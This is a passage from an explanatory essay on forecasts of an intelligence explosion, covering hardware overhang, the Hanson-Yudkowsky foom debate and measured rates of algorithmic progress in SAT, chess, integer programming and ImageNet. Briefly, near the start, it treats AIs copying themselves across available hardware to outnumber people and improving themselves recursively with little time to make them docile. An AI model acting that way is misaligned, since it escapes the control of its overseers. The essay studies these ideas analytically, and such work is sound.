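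If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving past the level of the brain while researchers struggle with the concepts. When they succeed, the excess computing power, called a hardware overhang, allows many copies of the AI to start work on improving AI at once. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual explosion, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He wrote that it was hard to argue coherently for an arrival that is both late and smooth.

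That is a problem for anyone reassured by Lanier or by Allen and Greaves. Sandberg thought a late breakthrough especially dangerous, because years of disappointing results would leave most societies unprepared. There would be little time to make the AI docile, and whoever was first would have strong reasons to compromise on safety. He suggested building institutions in advance, and even slowing Moore's law, but doubted that anyone would want to do either. Another option was to speed up *brain emulation*, copying a particular brain into a computer in fine detail, in the hope that hardware would be the last requirement to be met. But if neuroscience came last, there would be a hardware overhang when emulations arrived too.

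Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, also of the institute that became MIRI, made the same argument briefly in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). If computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find, there could be a "computing overhang" when somebody finds them. The AIs could then copy themselves across the available hardware and soon outnumber people.

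The following figures are invented for illustration. A human-level system needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second to run, the largest project has 10<sup>16</sup>, and hardware doubles every 18 months. If researchers find the software *t* years from now, the project can run

$$N(t) = \frac{10^{16}}{10^{15}} \times 2^{\,t/1.5}$$

copies. If they find it today, *N* is 10. Thirty years is twenty doublings, a factor of about a million, so if they find it then, *N* is about 10 million. The first discovery adds a small research group to the world, and the second adds the population of a large city.

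If only hardware changed, a project that found the software today would also have 10 million copies in thirty years. But people would spend those three decades living with a slowly growing number of AIs, whereas if the software were found thirty years from now, they would get all 10 million at once.

### When an overhang can form

The example assumes that the first human-level system needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second whenever somebody builds it. But the first system could need more than that if hardware is plentiful, because researchers could then use an inefficient method that would have been impractical earlier.

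Let *R* be the computing power that a human-level system would need with the best methods known at a given time, and let *A* be the computing power of the largest project. *R* falls as methods improve, and *A* rises as hardware gets cheaper. The system first becomes possible when the two curves meet. If both curves are smooth, *A* equals *R* at that moment, so the project can run exactly one copy and there is no overhang. This is true even if the curves took a century to meet and better methods would have made the system possible at any time during that century.

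Now suppose that the best methods known today would need 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP per second, and that improvements halve this requirement every year. After thirty years, the requirement has fallen about a billionfold, to roughly 10<sup>22</sup>. The largest project's computing power has meanwhile grown a millionfold, also to about 10<sup>22</sup>, which is just enough to run one system. In this case too, software was missing for thirty years, since an efficient enough program could have run on the first machine. The table compares this case with the two earlier ones.

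| How the software arrives | Copies at first | Copies 5 years later | Copies 10 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers find a 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP-per-second program today | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Researchers find the same program in 30 years, in one leap | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Methods improve steadily, and the curves meet in 30 years | 1 | 300 | 100,000 |

In the first two rows, only hardware improves after the discovery. In the last row, methods keep improving too, and the number of copies roughly triples each year. The last row describes a late arrival without a jump, a combination Sandberg had found hard to defend. The number of copies still reaches 10 million in about 14 years, compared with 30 in the early case. So a late arrival through steady improvement could be harder to adapt to than an early one, but it would give the world years of warning that a leap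 would not.

An overhang therefore needs *R* to fall in a jump. The size of the jump also limits the size of the overhang. Suppose one discovery divides the requirement by *J*. Then the number of copies the project can run immediately afterwards is

$$N = \frac{A}{R_{\text{after}}} = J \times \frac{A}{R_{\text{before}}} < J,$$

because *A* was still less than *R* before the discovery. To have 10 million copies on the first day, the final discovery must cut the requirement by more than 10 million times on its own. If the same total improvement came from five equal insights, each would be worth a factor of 25, and the last could leave room for at most 25 copies. If it came from a thousand equal improvements, each would be worth 1.6 percent, and there would be room for just one. So even the insight view doesn't imply a large overhang. The last insight has to be far larger than the others.

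A long serial bottleneck doesn't change this. If researchers had to take a thousand small steps in order, progress would be slow, but each step would still lower *R* only slightly. Shulman and Sandberg's bottleneck explains why software might be late, but an overhang would also require the last step to be large.

Surplus hardware can also appear when software improves smoothly. *A* is the hardware that the largest AI project has, which may be a small part of what exists. When AI programs ran at 1 MIPS, the industry as a whole had vastly more computing power. If a project with a thousandth of the world's suitable computers produced a convincing system, investors might quickly fund the use of the rest, although people would have to buy or rent the machines first. Training can also create a surplus, because a project that can barely afford to train one system can usually run many copies afterwards,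 as with the 50,000 chips in the earlier example. This kind of surplus matters more to present-day arguments about overhang than it did to Shulman and Sandberg's.

### Thresholds

People who expect a sudden arrival can reply that smooth progress in efficiency doesn't rule out a jump in what a system can do. *R* is the requirement for a particular level of ability. If that level depends on several parts working together, *R* could stay too high to meet until the last part is ready and then fall sharply, even though each part improved slowly.

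Kurzweil's plan can serve as an example. Suppose a working mind needs all of several hundred brain regions, and researchers model ten a year. The number of modeled regions would rise in a straight line. But the software might have no general intelligence until the last essential region was added, and then have a great deal. If hardware had been growing in the meantime, there would be an overhang.

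This is a serious reply, because it allows gradual research to produce a sudden result. But it applies only when incomplete systems are useless. Watts's models covered only hearing, yet they improved a speech recogniser. Researchers can also often make up for a poor component with more computing. For example, a chess program that scores positions crudely can partly compensate by looking further ahead. Where this works, the computing required falls before the last component is perfect, and weaker versions of the full system appear first.

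It is also possible that no known method would work, however much computing power was available, in which case *R* is infinite until a discovery makes it finite. The unsigned notes of 1976 came close to this view. In principle, a big enough computer might produce intelligence by simulating evolution, so *R* may never have been infinite, but it would have been so large that one good idea could remove most of it. The two-curve analysis can't settle whether this will happen, because nobody can measure *R* for a system that doesn't exist yet.

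### A few insights or thousands

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the organization that later became MIRI, argued over the size of the missing steps. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought a fast rise was likely and would probably happen within a single project. Hanson expected improvement to spread over many teams and the wider economy.

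Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that planned to develop a set of tools for improving one another and keep them secret until its costs were low enough to take over most industries. He then considered a real attempt. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an American computer engineer, proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and video conferencing. Engelbart understood more about where computing was going than almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Their tools had not made them radically more productive, even at improving tools.

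Hanson argued that besides a few key insights, most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He did not think Engelbart had missed a few key insights, and he doubted that even traveling through time to see modern software would have helped him much. He asked why a small team of AI minds should escape a limit that had stopped Engelbart.

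This is only one case, and Hanson chose it, but it shows the difference between the idea behind a tool, which one person can have decades early, and the many details that make the tool worth using. Hanson extended the point to knowledge when he defended Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. He thought that an intelligent system has to know a great many things and that its overall design matters less. If most of what an AI needs is knowledge, no single discovery can supply it. Yudkowsky gave much more weight to understanding how intelligence works. He argued that a deep insight makes many later problems easier because researchers can then see which possibilities are worth trying.

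Hanson also listed conditions under which the best competitor in a field will be far ahead of the others. One was "lumpy design", in which quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones. If a product's quality is the average of *n* independent choices of equal weight, the spread between competitors is proportional to 1/√*n*, so products that depend on 10,000 choices would vary only a fiftieth as much as those that depend on four. Information leaks reduce the differences further, since rivals can copy what works. Hanson thought this explained why farming and industry had spread among many groups, while our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth.

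Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added *recursivity*, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents, but the people still had the same brains. An AI that improved AI would be changing the thing that did the improving. Hanson replied that he saw no reason for AIs to build up a greater advantage than teams of people with tools. They ended the debate without agreement. (Hanson later proposed to test the lumpiness of progress with citation counts.)

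Recursivity is another way smooth progress can end in a sudden change. Yudkowsky compared it to the first nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom causes on average *k* more to split. Suppose that each round of improvement in an AI likewise makes possible another round *k* times as large. If *k* is less than 1, the rounds add up to 1/(1 − *k*) times the first, which is 2 times when *k* is 0.5 and about 1,700 times when *k* is 0.9994. A tiny change in the design that raises *k* from 0.9994 to 1.0006 would make the rounds grow without limit instead of dying out.

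*Why AI may not foom* objects that this comparison doesn't show how long the process would take in AI. Activity in the reactor doubled every two minutes because each round of splitting took very little time, and nobody has shown that AI would be similar. The arithmetic supports this. When *k* is 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 rounds, or 96 years if each round of AI research takes a month. Crossing the threshold brings a fast rise only if *k* then climbs well above 1 or the rounds are very short. The essay also doubts that bursts of ideas that either die out or multiply describe well how minds work.

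Yudkowsky took up the gap in a 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which identified the key issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI or its owners can put mental work into better algorithms or faster computers, which then yield more mental work, and the key issue is how much each round adds. The report considered several bodies of evidence, including chess programs, Moore's law and human evolution. Human brains are roughly four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky argued that evolution would not have kept enlarging them if each addition had brought sharply smaller benefits. The weakness of this evidence is that much of humanity's power comes from knowledge that people accumulated over thousands of years while their brains hardly changed.

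The report made no forecast. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down the return curves it believed in, so that others could check which were already inconsistent with the historical record. He hoped economists would take up the problem. Hanson's thousands of small insights and Yudkowsky's few deep ones could then be restated as claims about measurable quantities.

The report is also relevant to an unresolved tension in Shulman and Sandberg's argument. They explained the lateness of software by saying that adding researchers doesn't speed up research much. But the sharp explosion at the end depends on millions of AI copies doing research. If ten thousand people can't do in one year what a thousand can do in ten, ten million copies may not be able to either.

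Speeding up the copies would help more than adding to their number. Yudkowsky observed that if a laboratory closes at night so that its researchers can sleep, its progress must be limited more by the researchers than by the instruments. An AI that thought a thousand times faster would ease that limit, but an experiment that takes a month to run would still take a month. Sandberg once asked a mailing list which factor would most limit the speed at which intelligence could amplify itself, and his candidates included experiments, investment, the complexity of software and the supply of hardware. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes his list and argues that none of these factors is likely to prevent an explosion. But a bottleneck can still slow one. If the last serial steps were long experiments, the millions of researchers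 provided by an overhang would mostly have to wait for results.

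## 2013–2022: measuring algorithms from chess to linear programming

Yudkowsky had asked both sides to write down their return curves so that others could check them against history. There was little such history for algorithms, the exact procedures that programs follow. Engineers had tracked the speed of chips for decades, but few people had measured how fast programs improved on a fixed machine. In the same year, MIRI published a first attempt, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), by Katja Grace, a visiting researcher. She gathered the records that were easiest to find and called the result "a collection of first glances".

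### Grace's six domains

Grace wanted to know how much improvement a year of a researcher's time produces. Few records of that time exist, so she mostly measured the improvement alone. Where every program had run on the same machines, she could measure software's contribution directly. Elsewhere, she subtracted a rough estimate of the contribution from faster machines from the total improvement.

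The best data came from contests in *Boolean satisfiability* (SAT). A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and either finds values that make the formula true or shows that there are none. Chip designers use SAT solvers to look for errors. Grace compared the contests of 2007, 2009 and 2011 and found 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that had been solved in two consecutive contests. The best time fell by an average of 35 percent over two years, or 19 percent a year. Her summary gives a lower range for SAT as a whole, 5 to 15 percent a year. Some problems took almost as long as before, while others took a tiny fraction of the time, and speedups were larger on hard problems than on easy ones.

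Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. Grace estimated that hardware accounted for about half of that gain, though she called her estimates very noisy. One source of the noise was an older rule of thumb that a machine six times as fast could look one level deeper and gain 200 points. The rule implied that faster machines explained all the progress between 1978 and 1989, which Grace found implausible.

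Even a visible jump in the ratings was hard to interpret. The top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list jumped at the end of 2008, when a program called Rybka 3 took the lead. But the association switched to faster computers at the same time, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. Two other lists also jumped without a change in hardware, so some of the jump was due to the program. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the jump on the Swedish list equaled four years of ordinary progress, and no jump between 1984 and 2018 equaled more than ten.

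In the board game Go, a weaker player gets extra stones at the start. Programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, but unevenly. In a yearly challenge against strong young players, the record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and in another period it stayed the same for three years. Doubling a program's computing power gave it roughly a 65 percent chance of beating the same program without the extra power, with smaller gains at higher levels. Grace again thought hardware could explain about half the progress.

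Her other domains gave weaker evidence:

- In *factoring*, which means splitting a number into the primes that multiply to make it, the record had grown by about 5.5 digits a year, to 222 digits. The computing time that people spent on records had also grown about ten-thousandfold since 1990, and Grace left the shares of hardware and software open.
- In physics simulation, better methods and faster machines had contributed about equally, according to a report that argued for more spending on simulations.
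- In integer programming, solvers had roughly doubled in speed every year. These programs find the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, when some quantities must be whole numbers.
- In machine learning, accuracy was rising more and more slowly. Programs that analyse the grammar of sentences reached 90 percent in 1992 and about 93 percent in 2008. As with chess scores, a measure with a ceiling makes progress look slower near the top.

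Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as hardware had, mostly through small improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve over a few years. When AI Impacts restated the figure in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), it added "with low confidence".

The domains differ more than that range suggests. If chips double in speed every two years, an unchanged program needs 29 percent less time each year. Measured in doublings of speed, SAT solvers that improved by 5 to 15 percent a year progressed at between a seventh and a half of the hardware rate, while integer programming progressed at twice that rate.

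Grace also warned that the problems people report on tend to be those where progress was fast. She trusted contests more than surveys made afterwards, and advised treating many of the estimates as optimistic. Developers also work hardest on what a benchmark measures, so other qualities may improve more slowly. Her SAT data show how much the choice of problems can matter. One researcher had collected examples to show how far solvers had come, and on one of them the time fell from 311 seconds with a 1994 solver to 0.02 seconds with a 1996 solver. At the contest rate of 19 percent a year, that improvement would have taken 46 years. (The periods differ too, and a major new method arrived between those two solvers.)

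### The 43-million-fold speed-up

The most famous figure about algorithms, which Kurzweil cited against Allen and Greaves, comes from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A council of scientists that advises the US president used it in 2010 to support the claim that gains from algorithms had far exceeded gains from processors in many areas. Sherry and Thompson quote the original account in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 took roughly one minute in 2003. Processors had become about 1,000 times faster, and algorithms accounted for the remaining factor of about 43,000.

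The headline figure is 82 years, or 43 million minutes, divided by roughly one minute. It is less precise than it looks. The 82 years must be an estimate, since no one ran the computation for that long, and if "roughly one minute" had been 90 seconds, the figure would be 29 million.

The split is also less lopsided than it sounds. The hardware factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, and the algorithmic factor of 43,000 is a little over fifteen. Measured in doublings, algorithms supplied about 60 percent of the progress on this problem.

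The greatest weakness of this evidence is that it covers only one problem, which Grötschel picked when the outcome was known. Grace thought he very likely chose it because the speed-up was large. Other problems or periods can give very different results. Linear programming is a simpler relative of integer programming in which quantities can be fractions. For one type of linear programming, Grace found a report of a 3,300-fold gain from algorithms and a 1,600-fold gain from hardware up to 2004. Between 2004 and 2011 the algorithms hardly improved.

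Broader tests of integer programming do confirm large gains. Robert Bixby, a co-founder of the companies behind the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, compared successive versions of CPLEX on 1,852 practical problems, apparently all on the same machine. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that solvers became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, or nearly 20 doublings, not counting hardware gains. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that Bixby ran one of the companies and had an incentive to show progress. It also notes that the tests stopped any run that took too long, which made the older versions look faster than they were and so understated the progress.

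Koch and colleagues (2022) made a more independent comparison, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarises. They tested solvers from about 2001 against solvers from 2020. Over that period, computers became about 20 times faster, while algorithms improved about 9-fold for linear programming and 50-fold for integer programming. Algorithms therefore supplied somewhat less than half of the doublings in speed for linear programming and somewhat more than half for integer programming. A 50-fold gain in nineteen years is much slower than Bixby's pace. Koch and colleagues thought their averages understated the progress, because they excluded many problems that new solvers finish in seconds but old ones could not finish.

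*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) says of integer programming that "no single technique explains the gains". Developers improved how solvers simplify a problem beforehand, divide it into cases, rule cases out and guess good solutions early. This fits well with the view that algorithmic insight comes by gradual search, at least for products that companies maintain for decades and test on thousands of problems.

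### Textbook algorithms improve in leaps

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), a systematic survey of algorithms, found almost the opposite pattern. To avoid choosing famous successes, Sherry and Thompson started from 57 textbooks and traced the history of every problem the textbooks treated as important through more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped algorithms that solve the same problem exactly into 113 families.

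Sherry and Thompson measured how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, *n*. Suppose one method of sorting a list takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps and another takes about *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n*. For a thousand items, the second is about 100 times as fast, and for a million items about 50,000 times. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered this rate of growth in the worst case. They compared each algorithm family's average yearly improvement with that of processors between 1978 and 2017.

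| Size of problem | Median family's improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all. In some cases the first algorithm may already have been the best possible, and in others researchers may have lost interest. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, usually because someone found a faster replacement for an exponential-time method. For example, the algorithms in one family arrange a search tree so that lookups take the fewest steps on average. The obvious method takes exponential time, but in 1971 Donald Knuth reduced that to about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. In the same year Hu and Tucker reduced it to about *n* log *n*, which is still the best rate for an exact answer. Sherry and Thompson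 described algorithmic improvements as "large, but infrequent", in contrast to the smooth progress of chips.

Some of this apparently strong support for the insight view comes from the method of counting. A programmer who makes a solver ten times faster without changing how its number of steps grows with problem size adds nothing to the count, so the survey leaves out most of what Bixby measured. The starting point also matters, because the first algorithm in a family is often a brute-force method that nobody would use on a large problem, and the first clever idea after it is counted as an enormous gain.

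A better growth rate can also be useless in practice. The Coppersmith–Winograd method of multiplying large tables of numbers, from 1990, has a lower growth rate than earlier methods, but its fixed overhead is so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation. To check whether this was common, they reconstructed the full number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of the families. The overhead had mostly not grown, so such cases seem to be exceptions.

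Grace's smooth curves and these leaps can both be accurate. If a hundred problems each improve a thousandfold in one leap, at random times over fifty years, the chart for each problem is flat except for one jump. But about two problems leap every year, so the average rises by about a fifth of a doubling each year, with only small wobbles. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* gives this averaging as part of the reason Bixby's results look smooth. For forecasting AI, it therefore matters whether progress in general intelligence is more like progress on a single problem or the average over many.

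### Old programs on new machines, and the reverse

Subtracting an estimate for hardware assumes that the contributions of hardware and software are separate. The direct test is to run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), using three solvers from 1996 to 2003, three from 2016 to 2019, and computers from 1999 and 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows the average number solved.

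| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old machine did slightly better than old software on the new machine, though the two sides tie at 124 problems if a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers solved it. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

The table also shows that the gains from hardware and software depended on each other. A new machine alone added 27 solved problems and new software alone added 41, but together they added 138, so about half of the gain appeared only when the two were combined. Part of this may come from the scoring, since a combined speed-up can bring many problems under the time limit at once. But some new programs also suited new machines better. MapleSat19, the best solver on the 2019 computer, was the worst of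 the new solvers on the 1999 one, and Fichte and colleagues suspected that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware.

The experiment also had to use problems small enough for a 1999 machine and easy enough for the old solvers to finish some of them. That excludes the large problems on which new methods may help most.

### Kasparov's level on a home computer

Chess offers the longest record for the same kind of test, and it bears directly on whether hardware can be good enough before the software is. Deep Blue combined 30 ordinary processors with 480 chips built only for chess. The forum contributor hippke asked how much of that machine a better program would have made unnecessary. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke had Stockfish 8, then a few years old, play about 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and older programs, imitating a slower computer by limiting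 the number of positions it could examine. The results led to the estimate mentioned earlier, that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer of 1994.

hippke later revised that date. The 2020 post had converted speeds into years through general processor ratings. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke used records of how fast Stockfish actually runs on old processors, and the date moved to 1997. Programs of the time reached the same level on home computers only around 2006. So for roughly ten years, the hardware for champion-level chess at home existed without the program.

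In the same data, Stockfish plays at roughly Kasparov's rating when it examines about 80,000 positions per move. Deep Blue could examine that many in less than a thousandth of a second. The comparison is rough, because the two programs do different work at each position and ratings from computer tournaments may not match human ones. Even so, most of Deep Blue's computing power went to making up for weaker software.

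This gap closed without a leap, since home chess programs passed the human champion through steady gains of software and hardware together.

A new program may do better in such tests because its methods are better on any machine, or because its developers adapted it to bigger machines. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate the two explanations. The experiment had to measure how many times less computing a new program needs to match an old one on the old machine, and how many times more an old program needs to match a new one on the new machine. If the second ratio is much larger, adaptation explains part of the apparent progress.

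For the second measurement, hippke set the 1990s program Rebel 6 against a current Stockfish overnight. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed that it was stronger but not by how much. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke therefore compared two versions of Stockfish about eight years apart. Typical good processors had become about 8 times faster in that time. The older version needed 32 times the computing power to match the newer one, so software had contributed five doublings, compared with three from hardware. These were fast games, and hippke had not confirmed the result for longer ones.

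Christiano later used hippke's graphs to make a longer comparison, between Stockfish 8 and Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer championship. With modern methods, a team could have won in 1995 with about a fiftieth of Fritz's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold. Hardware therefore mattered more for reaching the 1995 level of play, but software mattered much more for reaching the 2015 level, which Fritz could hardly reach on any amount of computing power. Extra computing power also adds less as a program gets stronger. In hippke's tests, doubling it added more than 300 points for the weakest version of Stockfish and 14 for the strongest.

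Thompson and colleagues found by statistical methods that computing power explains 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. As with their figure for rating points, better programs may have caused some of the improvement attributed to computing power. hippke's experiments avoid that problem, but they cover only chess.

### Four jumps, and what came last

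Some algorithms did bring sudden large gains. Each gain required an idea, a working program and sufficient hardware. Software lagged hardware only when the idea or the program came last.

The *fast Fourier transform* is the standard example of a large leap. A Fourier transform finds the frequencies that make up a signal, such as the notes in a recording. The direct method compares every measurement with every frequency, which takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps. The fast method splits the measurements into two halves, transforms each half and combines the results, and it splits the halves in the same way until only single measurements remain. This takes about *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* steps. For a million measurements,

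$$n^2 = 10^{12}, \qquad n\log_2 n \approx 2 \times 10^{7},$$

which is a 50,000-fold saving. A computer that performs a million steps per second would need nearly twelve days for the direct method and 20 seconds for the fast one.

James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform in 1965, but Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out essentially the same idea around 1805 to calculate an asteroid's orbit. His example had twelve observations, and splitting the work into groups of three and four cuts 144 multiplications to 84, so people had little reason to notice it. The gain became enormous only when people had computers and long digital signals. Computers had existed for about two decades when Cooley's program made the method widely known.

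The *number field sieve* is the fastest known method for factoring large numbers of no special form. John Pollard proposed it in 1988 for numbers of a special kind, and others extended it to general numbers. Its advantage over the previous best method, the quadratic sieve, grows with the size of the number. The leading terms of the standard running-time formulas suggest that the quadratic sieve is about 3 times as fast at 100 digits, that the two are equal near 125 digits, and that the number field sieve is about 30 times as fast at 200 digits. The true crossing point can differ because these estimates omit smaller terms. In 1994 a large team used the quadratic sieve to factor a famous 129-digit number. The number field sieve took the record for general numbers in 1996, with a 130-digit number.

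In this case, the idea became useful only once programmers had made it practical and computers were fast enough to attempt numbers on which it beat the old method, which happened at roughly the same time. Grace's chart of factoring records rises fairly steadily through those years, because switching to a new method causes no jump if it starts out performing only as well as the old one.

CPLEX is a clear case of the program coming last. Version 6.5, from 1999, solved integer-programming problems about ten times as fast as the previous version on the same hardware. Much of the gain came from *cutting planes*, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. Ralph Gomory had described a general way to generate them in 1958, but for decades most specialists thought they worked badly in practice. Bixby's team went through the unused theory and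 put it into code. A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, which is about a sixth of all the progress between 1991 and 2015, or four years of progress at the average pace.

Linear programming also had the reverse case, in which an important idea produced no useful program. A 1979 proof showed that the ellipsoid method can always solve these problems in a reasonable number of steps. But *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that no implementation ever performed satisfactorily. New versions of the much older simplex method, which has no such guarantee, performed extremely well. A survey of growth rates like Sherry and Thompson's would record the ellipsoid method as a leap but omit CPLEX 6.5.

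Computer Go improved suddenly when an idea arrived after the hardware it needed. Go programs had long judged positions by hand-written rules, and good rules were hard to write. In 1993 Bernd Brügmann tried playing many random games from a position and choosing the move that won most often. In 2006 Rémi Coulom, and separately Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, found ways to concentrate the random games on the most promising lines of play, a method called *Monte Carlo tree search*. Computers in 2006 were fast enough to benefit at once, and somewhat older ones probably were too, at least on small boards.

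Programmers then refined it quickly. In a 2008 test that Grace reproduces, the leading program MoGo needed 64 random games per move to play as well as a weaker program that used 1,024. The new idea sped up progress, which came through many intermediate programs. Over several years, Go programs rose from middling to strong amateur play, long before AlphaGo added neural networks to the search.

The best-known leap in SAT solving was similar. In the late 1990s, solvers began to record the cause of each contradiction they met, so that they never repeated the same mistake. Fichte and colleagues attribute the resulting "CDCL Revolution" to this technique combined with better data structures and better rules for choosing what to try next. On their 1999 computer, a textbook solver with the new design completed 31 problems and one with the old design completed 6, so the idea was already usable on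 the machines of the time.

### Hanson's puzzle

In June 2013, with a draft of Grace's report in hand, Robin Hanson asked why algorithms seemed to improve about as fast as hardware. Computing had become about a million times cheaper in forty years, a rate almost nothing else had matched. He found it odd that algorithms kept pace, because huge companies produce hardware progress through coordinated research and expensive factories, while better algorithms come from scattered individuals and small groups who copy one another and mostly work on their own special problems.

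Hanson's favoured explanation for the similar rates of progress in hardware and algorithms was that hardware limits how fast algorithms improve, because programmers always have more ideas than they can test and cheaper computing lets them test more. He later added a second possibility, that people already know better methods but can't use them until machines are big enough. A third is that insight arrives independently of hardware and the similar rates are a coincidence.

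| Explanation | A new method on an old machine | If hardware stopped improving |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap computing allows more trials | Usually works well | Algorithms slow down too |
| Known methods become usable at scale | Works badly | Gains of this kind soon stop |
| Insight is independent | Usually works well | Algorithms continue as before |

Hanson derived a sharper test from the first explanation. The speed of single processors had levelled off, but the number of processors working in parallel was still growing. If hardware drives algorithmic progress, parallel algorithms should keep improving, while progress on algorithms that must run step by step should slow. He also concluded that governments would do better to fund hardware than algorithms, since better algorithms would follow anyway, and that software improving itself on fixed hardware would have less room for huge gains.

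The experiments with old machines suggest that the second explanation is incomplete, because modern SAT solvers and chess programs are much better than old ones even on computers from the 1990s. But the explanation does fit the number field sieve, the early history of the Fourier transform, and perhaps some of the gain in SAT solving that appeared only when new programs ran on new machines.

Trials and independent insight are harder to tell apart, because both predict that new methods will work on old machines. The way people develop chess programs supports the trials explanation. According to hippke, developers test changes in games of about 30 seconds, because they could not play thousands of long games after each change. On computers a hundred times slower, they could have run only a hundredth as many tests, though the finished program would still have run well on them.

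Sherry and Thompson's survey favours independent insight, at least for textbook problems. In the 1970s researchers improved 34 percent of the families known by then. The share fell in later decades, although computers kept getting faster. Mathematicians can find a better growth rate with pencil and paper, so cheap computing may not have helped them much. (Some families had also reached their theoretical limit.)

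The rates of software and hardware progress may match less closely than Hanson supposed. He relied on Grace's early figures and on examples such as Grötschel's, many of which people had chosen because they showed fast improvement. In Sherry and Thompson's broader sample, improvement ranged from nothing to more than 1,000 percent a year, and the median algorithm family improved more slowly than hardware even for problems of a billion items. An average near the hardware rate may reflect the choice of problems more than a common cause.

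Labour also complicates every explanation, because the number of computer scientists grew along with computing power, and the extra researchers could account for a correlation between hardware and algorithms. A clean test would need a field in which computing power stagnated while the number of researchers kept growing, or the reverse. Moravec's account of AI research before 1990 comes close, since the power available to each program stayed at about 1 MIPS while many more groups bought machines. He reported little progress in those years and quick results afterwards, as Hanson's first two explanations predict. If either is right, methods can't keep falling further behind hardware, because each new generation of machines also helps people find better methods or use the ones they have.

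## 2012–2021: deep learning as a test of the two views

In autumn 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, using methods that were mostly decades old. Its win raised a version of the question Hanson asked in June 2013, of why algorithms improved about as fast as hardware. Supporters of the insight view and of the search view have both cited AlexNet since.

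### AlexNet and the wait for graphics chips

In the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, teams trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The organisers scored every program on the same unseen photographs. A program could offer five labels for each photograph and was wrong only if none matched. The results below come from the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), except those for the last two years, which come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

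| Year | Winner's error | Fall since the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |

AlexNet's nearest rival in 2012 had an error of 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The rival programs relied on hand-designed descriptions of edges, textures and colours, an approach that had stopped improving. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep network in the contest's first two years, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012. By 2014 nearly every entry was a deep network.

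AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measured AlexNet's improvement in years of ordinary progress. Error had fallen by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet cut it by another 9.4. That is about four years of progress in one, or a discontinuity of three years. The discontinuity is four years using the logarithm of the error and six using its reciprocal. All three estimates are below the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial, but none deserves much confidence because the trend before AlexNet consists of only two contests.

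Later results suggest that AlexNet mainly changed the rate of progress. It cut the error by 36 percent, which was about four times the previous year's cut but not unusual compared with the cuts of the next three years.

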